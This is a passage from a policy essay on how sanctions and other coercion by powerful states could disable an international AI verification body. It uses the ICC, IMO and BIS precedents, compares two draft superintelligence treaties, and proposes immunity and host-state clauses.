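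An AI verification body may rely on private monitors in the same way, for instance to trace chip shipments or study satellite images of data centres. A hostile state could cripple a small firm or charity that does this work without acting against the body itself, and the inspectors would lose a source of evidence they might not be able to replace.

### Russia's measures against the court

Russia, another non-member, is as hostile to the ICC as the United States is. In 2023 and 2024, Russian authorities issued arrest warrants for the court's prosecutor and eight of its judges in retaliation for the court's warrant against Putin. A 2023 Russian law also makes it a crime to cooperate with the court (Human Rights Watch).

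These measures threaten people with prison, nominally a harsher penalty than an asset freeze, but a Russian warrant can be enforced only where Russian police or a cooperating government can make the arrest. It gives a Dutch bank no reason to close a judge's account, because the bank does not need Russia's permission to move euros or dollars. Human Rights Watch describes over-compliance with the American sanctions but reports nothing similar in response to the Russian warrants.

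The court can largely work around the Russian measures by keeping the people they name away from Russia and states friendly to it. An inspectorate would find that harder because inspectors have to visit the places they inspect, while judges can hear cases in The Hague. A warrant from one large state could keep inspectors out of several others. Russia's methods might therefore do more harm to an AI verification body than they have done to the court, even without any financial reach.

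### Reach and membership

The American and Russian campaigns against the ICC are useful to compare because they have the same target and both states are outside the treaty. But the court, its staff and its banks depend more on the United States, which controls a currency and many suppliers that the court needs for its work, while Russia controls neither. In the shipping dispute, the American advantage was control over access to its ports and large market, so a state could have similar leverage without issuing a major currency.

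Membership does not seem to restrain a state with this reach. The clearest policy change in these cases came from pressure by a member, which could threaten other governments and then vote alongside them. If a powerful state joined an AI agreement, it would pay dues and open its data centres to inspection, but it would also gain a vote on what the inspectors may do. Safer bank accounts would not have helped the IMO, because the threats were aimed at its members.

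Giving each member one vote makes this worse, because a small island state's vote counts as much as China's and a coercing state can concentrate on the governments least able to resist. The diplomats' accounts of the shipping talks fit that pattern. So does a complaint from the ICC judge Solomy Balungi Bossa of Uganda, who told the coalition that the United States first sanctioned her and a Peruvian colleague, but not the judges from Canada, the United Kingdom and Poland on the same bench. She believed this was because Uganda and Peru carry less weight. That is her impression, and the United States later sanctioned the Canadian judge, but targeting judges from less influential countries first would be a sensible way to apply pressure.

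The evidence is thin. Apart from the American sanctions on the ICC, the comparison rests on four cases, all since 2023, and the United States applied the pressure in three of them. The cases are not a representative sample, because they are prominent public disputes chosen to differ in the type of pressure used and in whether the coercing state was a member. They leave out threats that worked without becoming public. The IMO writes rules but does not inspect anyone, and in none of the four cases did a member withhold its dues, which is probably the most familiar form of financial pressure. The cases can show which kinds of pressure are possible, but not how often each succeeds.

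| Target | State applying pressure | Inside or outside the regime | Lever | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC and its officials, from 2025 | United States | Outside | Asset freezes, entry bans, then a listing of the whole court | Judges continued their cases; some members began to discuss limits on jurisdiction |
| States backing the shipping charge, 2025 | United States | Inside the IMO | Threats of port fees, visa limits and sanctions on officials | Members postponed adoption twice and took up a weaker text |
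| Francesca Albanese, from July 2025 | United States | Inside the UN, outside the ICC | Listing under the ICC order | She lost cards and access to the United States but continued to report; still listed |
| Three Palestinian organisations, from September 2025 | United States | Outside the ICC; the groups have no member states | Listing under the ICC order | Closed bank accounts, lost funding and staff |
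| ICC judges and prosecutor, 2023–2024 | Russia | Outside | Arrest warrants and a law against cooperation | Risk of arrest when travelling; no reported effect on banking |

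## Which states could coerce an AI verification body, and what the proposals provide

Joining an AI treaty would probably change how a powerful state applies pressure more than whether it does. The United States and China have most of the relevant leverage. The United States controls dollar payments, and American companies design most AI chips and run much of the world's cloud computing, the rented computers and software that most organisations now depend on. Few trading nations could give up access to China's market, and China also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts.

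Two draft treaties are detailed enough to show where each state would stand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes that governments halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA).

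The drafts share much of their wording. Both ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and require developers to report runs above 10^22. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility open to inspection. Practically every commercial AI data centre is above that threshold.

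### The United States and China both inside

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by an Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China as members and decide by consensus. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and coordinate inspections. Either government could veto the body's decisions, and council members would pay its entire regular budget.

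The United States or China could stop the work without using a sanctions list. Either could refuse to agree on a budget or a director-general, or tell its inspectors to withhold approval for training runs. Every run above the reporting threshold needs written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Other states would have a strong motive for coercion but weak means. The agreement denies AI chips to non-members. If one of them pursues superintelligence anyway, members may respond with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A government facing these measures might well want to disrupt the inspectors, but no third country could cut them off from dollars. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly every other state. That may be politically optimistic, but even on their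 own the two would certainly leave an outsider with few ways to apply financial pressure.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate joining. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI body would then depend on a non-member's cooperation for its most important records, those of new chips leaving the factory. Taiwan would have little reason to withhold that cooperation while the United States and China both supported the treaty.

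The greater danger is that one of the founders leaves. Members can withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which they must hand over or disable their large chip clusters under supervision. The United States and China both seem unlikely to do that willingly. The body would lose one of its two funders just as that state gained a reason to obstruct the inspectors. Governments change, as the ICC found, so even a treaty that both powers join at the start needs a plan for one of them leaving.

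### One of them outside

Scher and colleagues do not think a halt could work if only one of the United States and China joined. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A treaty with only one of the two would therefore probably be limited to more modest measures, such as common safety tests or the reporting of large training runs.

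If China joined and the United States did not, Washington could use every measure it has used against the ICC, and it would also have leverage over the agency's hardware. One check in the ISIA draft is for the agency to rerun declared computations at its own facility and compare the results. This requires AI chips, spare parts and software updates, most of which would probably come from American suppliers. A sanctions listing could stop all of these.

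It is less obvious that the United States would want to coerce a verification body. It would benefit, without paying, from inspectors who hold Chinese developers to a limit. Conflict would start over American companies that run data centres in member countries. Under the ISIA draft, a company planning a training run above the reporting threshold must first give the agency all its training code and supervised access to its data. China has a reserved seat on the council that oversees the agency. The draft forbids the agency to share what it learns about a declared run unless it finds a violation, but an American company and its government might not trust that promise.

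Scher and colleagues' text would be much harder to adapt to this membership. It requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, which reassures each of them as long as both are members. If the United States were not a member and the rule still applied to China, China would receive American companies' training code from any member country where those companies trained a model. The United States would then have good reason to attack the body.

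If the United States were a member and China were not, the body's bank accounts would be less exposed, because a payment from Paris to an inspectorate in Vienna does not normally pass through a Chinese bank. China's strongest option would be to pressure member governments. It could restrict rare-earth exports to them or shut their companies out of its market, much as the United States threatened the shipping charge's supporters with port fees. It could also forbid Chinese manufacturers to sell the inspectors cameras, sensors or network equipment.

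China's motive would come mainly from the chip restrictions. The ISIA draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Other chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process would also need the agency's authorisation, and many of these have uses outside AI. China has its own chipmakers, so the restrictions would not cut it off completely, but it would still have reason to treat the agency as the administrator of an embargo.

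### A treaty of middle powers

If the members of the European Union made a treaty with, say, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, both the United States and China could put pressure on their inspectorate. An inspectorate based in Europe would depend on American banks and software roughly as the ICC did, and its members would also have trade with China to protect. Neither power would lose much by disabling it, since neither would rely on its reports.

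The United States and China might still leave the verification body alone. Most leading AI development takes place in those two countries, so rules that applied only within the member countries would barely affect the strongest developers. The risk of coercion grows as the treaty becomes more useful. Members could insist on inspecting American and Chinese developers before letting them sell AI services in Europe or Japan. They could also withhold equipment, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory that AI chips need. Either step would give the members some influence over the United States and China, but it would also give those two countries a reason to threaten them.

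A verification body made up only of middle powers most needs protections agreed in advance. If the United States or China were a member, at least one large state would have an interest in keeping the inspectors at work. Without either, the middle powers would have to provide the money, banks and computing themselves before making any demand that the United States or China seriously disliked.

### Budgets, seats and immunities in the two drafts

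| | Scher and colleagues' agreement | ISIA treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China by consensus; the council can expand | A council of 15, mostly by majority, and a conference with one vote per member |
| Who pays | Council members, on a scale they set | All members, on a scale based on the United Nations one, with a floor and a ceiling |
| How members amend the treaty | Consensus of the council | Only if no member objects |
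| Seat of the body | None named | None named |
| Immunities | None in the articles on the body, inspections and enforcement | None |

None of the ISIA treaty's fifteen articles protects the agency from sanctions by non-member states. Neither do Scher and colleagues' articles on the council, the budget, inspections, disputes, enforcement and withdrawal. The closest provision in both bars members from imposing sanctions on another member for taking measured action to stop the development of superintelligence. But it binds only members, and it protects the government that acted rather than the inspectors.

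This omission is defensible because both drafts are illustrations that leave much detail to annexes or separate agreements. States set up the IAEA under its own statute more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and negotiators could likewise put an AI body's legal protections in a separate agreement. The ISIA draft also says that its writers are not well versed in international law. Since the two texts overlap heavily, their shared omission is weak evidence about AI treaty proposals in general. Anyone who adopts either as a starting point will still have to write these clauses from scratch.

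The two proposals' funding rules have different weaknesses. If the United States and China split the budget in Scher and colleagues' proposal equally, a refusal by either to pay would remove half of it. The ISIA treaty spreads the cost over all members and caps the largest share, so its agency would survive a refusal more easily. But that agency would have to collect from many more countries, through many more banks, and a non-member state with power over international payments could interfere with all of those transfers through a single sanctions listing.

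Amendment is another weak point. No ISIA member can lose its treaty rights to a hostile majority, which is an improvement on the shipping talks. But if members found after a crisis that they needed an immunity clause, an outsider could block it by winning over a single member government. The limits on training are easier to change. The council can revise them by majority with a quorum of ten, so six votes could be enough to raise a threshold so high that it no longer constrained anyone.

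### What happens when inspectors cannot work

A clause about chips gives outsiders another reason to attack the ISIA. If the agency judges that its methods cannot adequately verify what a set of chips is doing, members must switch those chips off, and inspectors or approved equipment must keep confirming that they are off. Members must also stop making AI chips at any factory the agency cannot monitor.

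These are sensible rules against cheating, but they do not distinguish between a member that hides its chips and an agency that has lost its bank account. If sanctions grounded the inspectors and disabled the software that reads their sensors, members would have to shut down data centres that had broken no rule, or keep them running in breach of the treaty. A non-member state competing with them in AI would gain either way. Sanctions on the ISIA could therefore stop part of its members' economies, a more serious effect than halting trials, which is the worst that sanctions on the ICC could do.

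The rule for training runs fails in the opposite direction, because a report counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline by giving notice. An agency without working email or staff might therefore approve every reported run that isn't banned outright, while its members were switching off their chips. Scher and colleagues' proposal avoids this by requiring signatures from American and Chinese inspectors, whose governments can pay them directly. But its technical body must still approve every transfer of AI chips, so sanctions against that body could delay deliveries.

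### Neutral sites and shared keys

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI verification needs an international institution. They think one is most valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. Two states could instead check each other directly, which would leave an outside state with no separate organisation to put on a sanctions list.

They would still need the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, preferably in a neutral country. The inspected state and the inspecting state would jointly guard it and monitor its hardware. But the host could seize the building by force or limit which people and equipment reach it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest several such centres in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. Their concern is with hosts, but having several centres would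 also help against an outsider that pressured one host. It would help much less if every centre bought its equipment from the same American company.

Some proposed schemes would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a digital licence. Several parties could each hold part of the key needed to issue it. If all of them must take part, any one of them can block the licence, and so can anyone able to stop one of them from acting. If each of five key holders has a 10 per cent chance of being unable to act at a critical moment, a system that needs all five fails about 41 per cent of the time, while one that needs any three fails less than 1 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the failures are independent. Sanctions would often hit several holders together, so the real advantage of needing only three would be smaller. Even so, a treaty designed to withstand coercion should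 not require unanimity to keep lawful computers running.

### Checking by national authorities

Other proposals leave most of the checking to national governments. A conditional treaty proposed in 2025 relies on national AI safety institutes, public bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced models. Each government pays its own institute's staff, usually in its own currency, so the central organisation would need little money. To stop them, a hostile state would have to sanction part of another government, which is a more serious diplomatic act than sanctioning an international office.

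Robert Trager and others proposed a certification scheme in 2023 that would also keep the central body small. As Harack and colleagues describe it, an international organisation would judge whether each country had put agreed AI standards into its domestic law, and national regulators would deal with the companies. Civil aviation, shipping and finance already have comparable arrangements. In a related option, states would send teams of experts to assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do to combat money laundering.

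These arrangements reduce the damage that a frozen bank account could do, but they produce weaker evidence, because an organisation learns less from reading laws and regulators' reports than from examining the chips. Harack and colleagues expect states to prefer direct checks when verifying others and indirect ones when others are verifying them. A government under outside pressure could also quietly tell its own institute to be lenient with a company, which would be harder to do with an independent inspectorate.

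Both proposals would still require computing equipment and software. A national institute that tests models on an American cloud service could lose access to it, just as an international agency could. But one government can buy its institute a replacement service more easily than a hundred governments can agree on one for their shared inspectorate.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that will have its headquarters in the city. China proposed the organisation in July 2025. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Reuters does not name the United States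 among the signatories. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

The agreement was probably not yet in force in mid-November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China had become the first of 38 founding members to approve it, and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

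Nothing in the published accounts suggests that WAICO will verify anything. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but does not mention inspections or a duty to declare chips or training runs. China says it will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, adds wider access to AI technology and services. Non-member states have much less reason to resent a body that offers training and technology than one that can report a violation.

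If WAICO's members later gave it inspection powers, its seat in Shanghai would keep it away from American territory but would give China, as host, influence over which staff and equipment could enter. Banks might also be wary of WAICO from the start. Iran is already under American sanctions, so an Iranian contribution could cause trouble at a bank even if the United States never sanctioned WAICO itself.

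### A body limited to consenting states

An AI verification body could try to avoid a dispute over consent like the one between the ICC and Washington by inspecting only in countries that had agreed to it and reporting only on whether those countries kept their commitments. It would not try people or issue arrest warrants. A government that sanctioned such a body would find it harder to claim that it was defending its own citizens, and other governments might be more willing to help the inspectors.

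That argument has some merit, but the United States has also threatened the IMO's members and sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the UN expert, even though neither the IMO nor Albanese had any power to prosecute Americans.

It is also hard to verify AI development without involving non-member states. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. If only the third country has joined the treaty, inspectors there must either examine the foreign company's work or leave it unchecked. Exempting foreign companies would not help much, because domestic developers could then rent computing from them. With a threshold of 16 H100s, inspectors in almost any member country with a sizeable AI industry would soon encounter equipment belonging to an American or Chinese company.

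A treaty could still reduce friction with non-members. Both drafts encourage members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member countries, and both allow the council to request information from them. A body limited to consenting states could leave these tasks to national intelligence services. Members could also restrict chip exports under national law, through their own officials, instead of having the inspectorate authorise sales. A non-member might resent the restrictions just as much, but it would have less reason to blame the inspectors.

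Better privacy would help too. In one of Harack and colleagues' schemes, human assessors study sensitive data in a sealed facility and report only a yes or no answer to each question. A foreign company would have less to fear from a check that revealed whether it had followed the rules but not how it built its model. Nobody has shown that this works at scale, and both treaty drafts call for far more information.

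These limits would suit a modest treaty, such as one that confirmed how its members used their own government data centres. They do not suit the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, because they believe superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right, a body that ignored non-members would miss the developers of greatest concern. Members of a treaty that also covered non-members would have to accept that those states had a reason to retaliate, and prepare the inspectorate for it.

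## Immunities in the treaty and the agreement with the host state

An immunity is a legal rule that stops a state from using its ordinary powers against a protected body or person. States grant immunities to international organisations so that no single government can steer their work through its police, courts or finance ministry. These immunities usually cover an organisation's buildings, bank accounts and other property, its archives and messages, and the official acts of its staff. Neither of the two draft AI treaties contains any, so negotiators would have to borrow them from older organisations. The ICC's immunities are a good first test because they were all in force when the United States listed the court.

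### The ICC's agreements

The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, covers immunities briefly. Article 4 gives the court international legal personality, which lets it hold rights and make claims in its own name. Article 48 entitles it, in the territory of each member, to the privileges and immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes. That wording is so general that it would give a judge little help in deciding whether a creditor could seize the court's bank account.

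A separate treaty, the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Criminal Court* (2002), sets out the court's protections in more detail. Its parties may not search, seize, confiscate or otherwise interfere with the court's property and funds, "whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". This wording covers asset freezes, which are executive actions. The court may hold any currency, convert it and move it between countries free of financial controls. Its archives are inviolable even when others hold them, which would matter to an inspectorate that kept its records on a cloud company's servers. Judges, prosecutors and the registrar have the privileges of ambassadors while on court business, and they keep their immunity for official acts after they leave office.

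A state that joins the court becomes a party to this agreement only by ratifying it separately. According to ICC (2002), the agreement entered into force on 22 July 2004, two years after the court opened. In 2025 Human Rights Watch was still urging the members that had not ratified it to do so. Until they do, they owe the court only the general duty in Article 48.

The *Headquarters Agreement between the International Criminal Court and the host State*, which took effect on 1 March 2008, repeats the immunities for funds and archives and adds practical duties for the Netherlands. At the registrar's request, the Dutch authorities must secure the public services the court needs, such as post, telephones, electricity, water, sewage and snow removal. If a service fails or is about to, the court gets the same priority as essential Dutch state agencies. The court also does not have to notify the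 authorities of its financial transactions.

The immunities have to work through each state's own law and procedures, because a tax inspector or bank clerk is unlikely to consult a treaty. The court's registry prepared a note on the subject in 2024 and guidelines for governments in 2025, setting out measures to put the immunities into practice. Human Rights Watch wants members to commit to carrying out these measures.

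### The gap left for private banks

These agreements restrain governments much better than they restrain companies. A Dutch minister who froze the court's account would plainly breach the seat agreement, but a Dutch bank that closed the account because it feared US sanctions probably would not, since the ban on interference is aimed at state action. The court has a right to operate accounts in any currency, but no bank is obliged to open one.

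The court could argue that banking is one of the public services the Netherlands must secure, because the agreement lists services only as examples and one of its stated purposes is the court's long-term stability and independence. But the examples are utilities, communications and municipal services, so the Dutch government could reasonably answer that a commercial bank account is not that kind of service. An AI verification body should not have to depend on winning this argument once its bank gives notice.

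### Why the outsider owes nothing under the treaty

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. The ICC agreements protect the court's funds "wherever located and by whomsoever held", but this phrase only describes which property the parties must respect and does not bind other states. If a member's dues get stuck at a bank in New York, the United States, unlike the Netherlands, has made no promise not to seize them.

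This is awkward for the court's supporters, because the United States objects to the court on the same principle of consent. The court's territorial argument does not help them either, because applying it to bank accounts favours the United States, where the dollars are held.

### Attempts to bind non-members

The best-known authority for an international body's rights against non-member states is the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion on reparation for injuries. In 1948 an armed group in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation. Israel was not yet a member. The Court answered that the UN could claim even against a non-member, because its founders represented the vast majority of states and had the power to create a legal person that non-members also had to recognise.

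Cyril Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the ICC, applies this to the sanctions and concludes that the court could bring a claim against the responsible government for the harm the sanctions have done.

Standing to bring a claim is different from immunity, however. The court would still have to show that the United States had broken an obligation towards it. It would also need a tribunal other than the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties to a case. Without American consent to such a tribunal, the claim would amount to a diplomatic demand.

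The 1949 reasoning also depends on how many states created the organisation. The ICC has a fair case, since nearly two-thirds of UN members have joined, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). An organisation created by the United States and China, or by a dozen middle powers, would have a much weaker case.

Customary international law might help where treaties do not. It consists of rules that bind states generally because states follow them in practice and believe the law requires it. Some lawyers claim that respect for the immunities of international organisations has become such a rule. But most governments that respect these immunities have promised to do so by treaty, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a state without a treaty owes. The American sanctions are also state practice against such a rule.

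A government can also grant immunities under its own statute, such as the United States International Organizations Immunities Act. These immunities are useful while relations are good, but the body needs them most after the government has turned hostile. Unless the government has also made an international promise, it can then change its law to remove them.

### An immunity the United States had accepted

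The United States sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, although it has been a party to the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities since 1970. The convention gives experts on UN missions immunity from "legal process of every kind" for their official words and acts, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1989 that special rapporteurs count as such experts. Salvatore Davide argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *US Sanctions against UN Special Rapporteur Francesca Albanese Breach UN Immunities* (2026) that sanctioning her therefore breached US obligations under the convention.

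The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a sanctions listing is "legal process". Davide relies on a 1967 study by the UN Secretariat, which found that the phrase had been read broadly enough to include executive measures. The United States could object that the Secretariat was describing its own privileges. But the convention also grants experts whatever immunities they need to work independently, and freezing a rapporteur's money because of her reports seems incompatible with that.

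The United States might also argue that Albanese exceeded her mandate. Davide answers that a member state cannot decide this. In 1999 the International Court of Justice said that the UN Secretary-General has the main role in deciding whether an expert was acting officially. In October 2025 it advised that a member cannot set immunities aside just because it believes someone has abused them.

The Secretary-General's spokesman called the sanctions unacceptable but said the Secretary-General had no authority over special rapporteurs or their work. Davide thinks this misreads the rules, and he seems right, since being responsible for protecting experts is different from controlling what they write. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, which the convention would make decisive for both the UN and the United States.

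Albanese's binding immunity gave her a good legal argument but did not keep her off the sanctions list. An AI body might still gain from operating inside the UN, where its experts could invoke a convention that the United States has accepted. But the negotiators would have to accept UN politics and a budget that the non-member state could vote on.

### Unfriendly acts or breaches of law

Whether sanctions on an organisation are unlawful depends mostly on whether the sanctioning state owed it a legal obligation. No general rule of customary law forbids economic sanctions. A state that withdraws a benefit it never promised commits an act of retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful. If the sanctions breach an obligation, the state needs a justification. The usual one is that they are a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act in response to another party's earlier breach.

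JURIST (2025) summarises the American case for the sanctions on the ICC as a defence of sovereignty and consent. Ekwere (2026), a critic of the sanctions, concedes in *U.S. Sanctions Against the ICC* that general international law does not prohibit political or economic pressure on international courts. But he objects to calling the sanctions countermeasures. The rules on countermeasures concern states that have broken the law, and he argues that they were not designed to let one state disable a court that many others created by treaty.

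A countermeasure also requires a prior unlawful act by a state or organisation that is a subject of international law, according to Opinio Juris' *US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2025). This is awkward for Washington, because accusing the court of a breach would mean treating it as a legal person with obligations towards the United States. Opinio Juris expected that listing the whole court would probably require a new executive order that formally recognised its existence, but the administration used the old order.

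The argument that the sanctions are illegal also draws on other rules. Kai Ambos, in Verfassungsblog's *The Sanctioning of Law* (2025), cites Article 48 of the Rome Statute, which gives judges and prosecutors special protection; a 1973 convention on the protection of diplomats and similar officials; and Article 70 of the Statute, which makes it a crime to intimidate the court's officials or retaliate against them. The UN rapporteur Margaret Satterthwaite also said the sanctions would appear to fulfil the elements of Article 70, as Middle East Eye reports. In August 2026 a group of UN experts called the sanctions "unlawful interference in the administration of international justice".

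These arguments are weaker against the United States than they first appear. Article 48 binds only the court's members. Article 70 makes individuals criminally liable, which doesn't by itself show that their government had any obligation to the court. The 1973 convention is mainly about murder, kidnapping and violent attacks, so an asset freeze fits it poorly.

Governments that support the court have been more careful than the scholars. After the October listing, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom made a political objection, saying that they "regret and strongly disagree" with it (quoted in The Jewish Press, *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague*, 2026). The court itself spoke of an assault on "the very foundations of the international legal order" (News, *US threatens to dismantle war crimes court with sweeping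 sanctions*, 2026).

Under present law, a non-member state that freezes dealings with the ICC is probably engaging in retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, as far as the court's own property is concerned. The argument that such a freeze is illegal is strongest where the United States has accepted a specific immunity, as it has for UN experts. An AI body that inspected an American company's data centre with the host government's consent would be in much the same position as the court. The United States could not easily call the inspection a breach that justified countermeasures, but it would not need that justification to freeze dealings with the body, because it would have no legal obligations to it.

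Just Security cautions that strictly dividing sanctions into lawful and unlawful can obscure more than it clarifies. The distinction makes no immediate difference to an inspectorate trying to pay its staff. It matters more to the member governments, which have stronger grounds for retaliating if the sanctions broke an obligation.

### The Bank for International Settlements

Stronger promises protect the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which central banks own. Governments founded it in 1930 to handle Germany's First World War reparations, and they knew that any government in a crisis would be tempted to take its money.

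The first safeguard for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) was a set of binding commitments by its host state, reprinted in the bank's *Basic Texts* (2019). Switzerland promised Germany, Belgium, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan that it would give the bank's charter the force of law and would not repeal or change it without their agreement. The bank's statutes prevail over any conflicting Swiss law, present or future, and an arbitral tribunal settles disputes. Under the charter, the bank's property and the deposits entrusted to it are immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from seizure, confiscation, currency restrictions and similar measures.

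Six years later, governments decided that this wording expressed their intention imperfectly, and they signed a protocol in Brussels to clarify it. The protocol extends the immunity to third parties' assets that another institution holds in the bank's name or on its instructions. A government might otherwise have claimed that money kept outside the bank's own vaults was not immune.

The protocol is also open to governments that took no part in the original settlement. The British government's treaty database entry for the *Protocol regarding the Immunities of the Bank of International Settlements* (1936) records that China signed in December 1997, just over four months before it agreed to host a BIS office in Hong Kong. Mexico ratified in 2000 and signed an agreement to host an office in 2001. This order suggests that the bank, or its new hosts, wanted the protection in place first.

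Even this protocol leaves out the United States, whose currency matters most, although American banks helped to found the BIS.

The Swiss seat agreement of 1987 names a "freeze" among the measures from which the bank's property is immune, and it gives the staff pension fund the same protection. It also lets business partners sue the bank over financial transactions unless the parties have agreed to arbitration. That exception probably makes the immunities less of an obstacle to doing business, because companies are more willing to deal with an organisation they can sue over an unpaid bill.

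| | ICC privileges agreement | ICC seat agreement | BIS texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the immunity | States that ratified this agreement | The Netherlands | Switzerland, plus the parties to the 1930 settlement and 1936 protocol |
| Seizure and freezing | No interference of any kind by any branch of government | Same | No seizure in peace or war; the seat agreement names freezes |
| Money held elsewhere | Court's funds, whoever holds them | Same | Bank's property, whoever holds it, and third parties' assets held for the bank |
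| Moving money | Any currency, between any countries | Same, with no duty to notify the authorities | All operations its statutes permit, in Switzerland and abroad |
| Archives | Inviolable wherever they are | Same | Same |
| Services | Communications on a par with other organisations | Host secures public services; banking not listed | Communications on a par with other organisations |

The BIS text mentions freezes in a list of measures of "execution", which normally means enforcing a judgment or a debt. A lawyer could argue that a sanctions freeze enforces neither and is therefore not covered. The ICC's broader ban on executive interference covers sanctions more clearly, even though it never mentions freezing. An AI treaty would do best to include both the broader ban and an explicit mention of freezes.

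The customers of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) may protect it better than its legal immunities do. Central banks keep money there, so a government that froze the BIS's assets would be freezing other governments' funds and giving them a reason to respond. An inspectorate with a modest budget and no depositors would have to give its members other reasons to defend it.

### Clauses for an AI treaty

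The draft wording in italics below is the author's own. Some of it adapts the ICC and BIS agreements, but no source proposes these clauses for an AI verification body.

The basic immunity should be in the founding treaty itself, so that every state accepts it on joining:

*No party shall seize, freeze, block or otherwise restrict the property, funds or data of the Agency, including those that another person holds for it.*

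Putting the immunities in the treaty itself avoids the ICC's problem of members that never ratified the separate agreement. Including them in the original text is especially important for a treaty like the ISIA draft, where a single member's objection can defeat an amendment. The treaty should also require the head of the agency to state whether an inspector acted officially and to defend the inspector's immunity. Otherwise a sanctioned inspector could end up like Albanese, with a good argument for immunity that nobody at headquarters is willing to make.

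A host duty would deal with banks and suppliers that refuse lawful business:

*The host state shall ensure that the Agency can at all times hold accounts, make and receive payments, and obtain communications, computing and insurance. If no private supplier will provide a service on fair terms, the host state shall provide it.*

The second sentence matters more than the first because it gives the inspectors a government to turn to and removes the doubt about whether banking is a public service. The host could meet the duty through its central bank or a state-owned one, but this would be risky, because the sanctioning government could threaten whichever institution stepped in. A prospective host may therefore ask the other members to share the cost. They should probably agree, since a host that signs reluctantly may look for excuses later. The seat agreement should be in force before the body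 collects its first dues. The ICC worked for more than five years without one.

The members also need a clause about each other's conduct:

*No party shall recognise or enforce, or help another state to enforce, a measure by a non-party that restricts the Agency, its staff or its suppliers because of the Agency's work.*

Under such a clause, a member could not freeze the body's account at the request of the United States or ask its own banks to follow the US sanctions list. The clause binds only governments, so a bank could still refuse the account on its own initiative unless national law, such as a blocking statute, prohibited this.

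Finally, the body could prepare a second seat:

*The Agency shall maintain an agreement with a second state that provides the same immunities, premises and services, and shall keep there a current copy of its records.*

The ICC's privileges agreement allows the court to make arrangements with another country if it wants to sit outside The Hague, but it does not provide a standing agreement with a second host state. Having one in place would save months of negotiation in a crisis. It would not protect the body from American sanctions, which apply to a listed body wherever it sits, but it would help if the first host gave in to pressure or all of that host's banks refused to serve the body. The second state should therefore not depend on the same main banks and suppliers as the first, and two seats in the euro area would probably be too alike in this respect.

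None of these clauses would bind a non-member without its consent. The BIS protocol suggests a way to get that consent, which is to put the AI treaty's immunities into a protocol that non-members may sign without accepting inspections or paying dues. The United States might see some benefit in signing if the protocol also required inspectors to keep American companies' secrets and gave those companies a tribunal for complaints. The offer would be most attractive before the first serious quarrel. A later government could still break the promise, but it would be breaching an obligation its country had accepted, and the protocol could commit the parties in advance to arbitrate such disputes.

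## Funding rules and reserves

Even a body with strong immunities could run out of money while governments argue over whether a sanction is lawful. How long it can keep operating depends on who funds it and how much it has saved. Its income could come from assessed contributions, voluntary gifts, fees on the inspected industry, or an endowment. These sources differ most in how much money a single state or a frightened donor could take away, and how soon the loss would affect the body.

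### Assessed contributions

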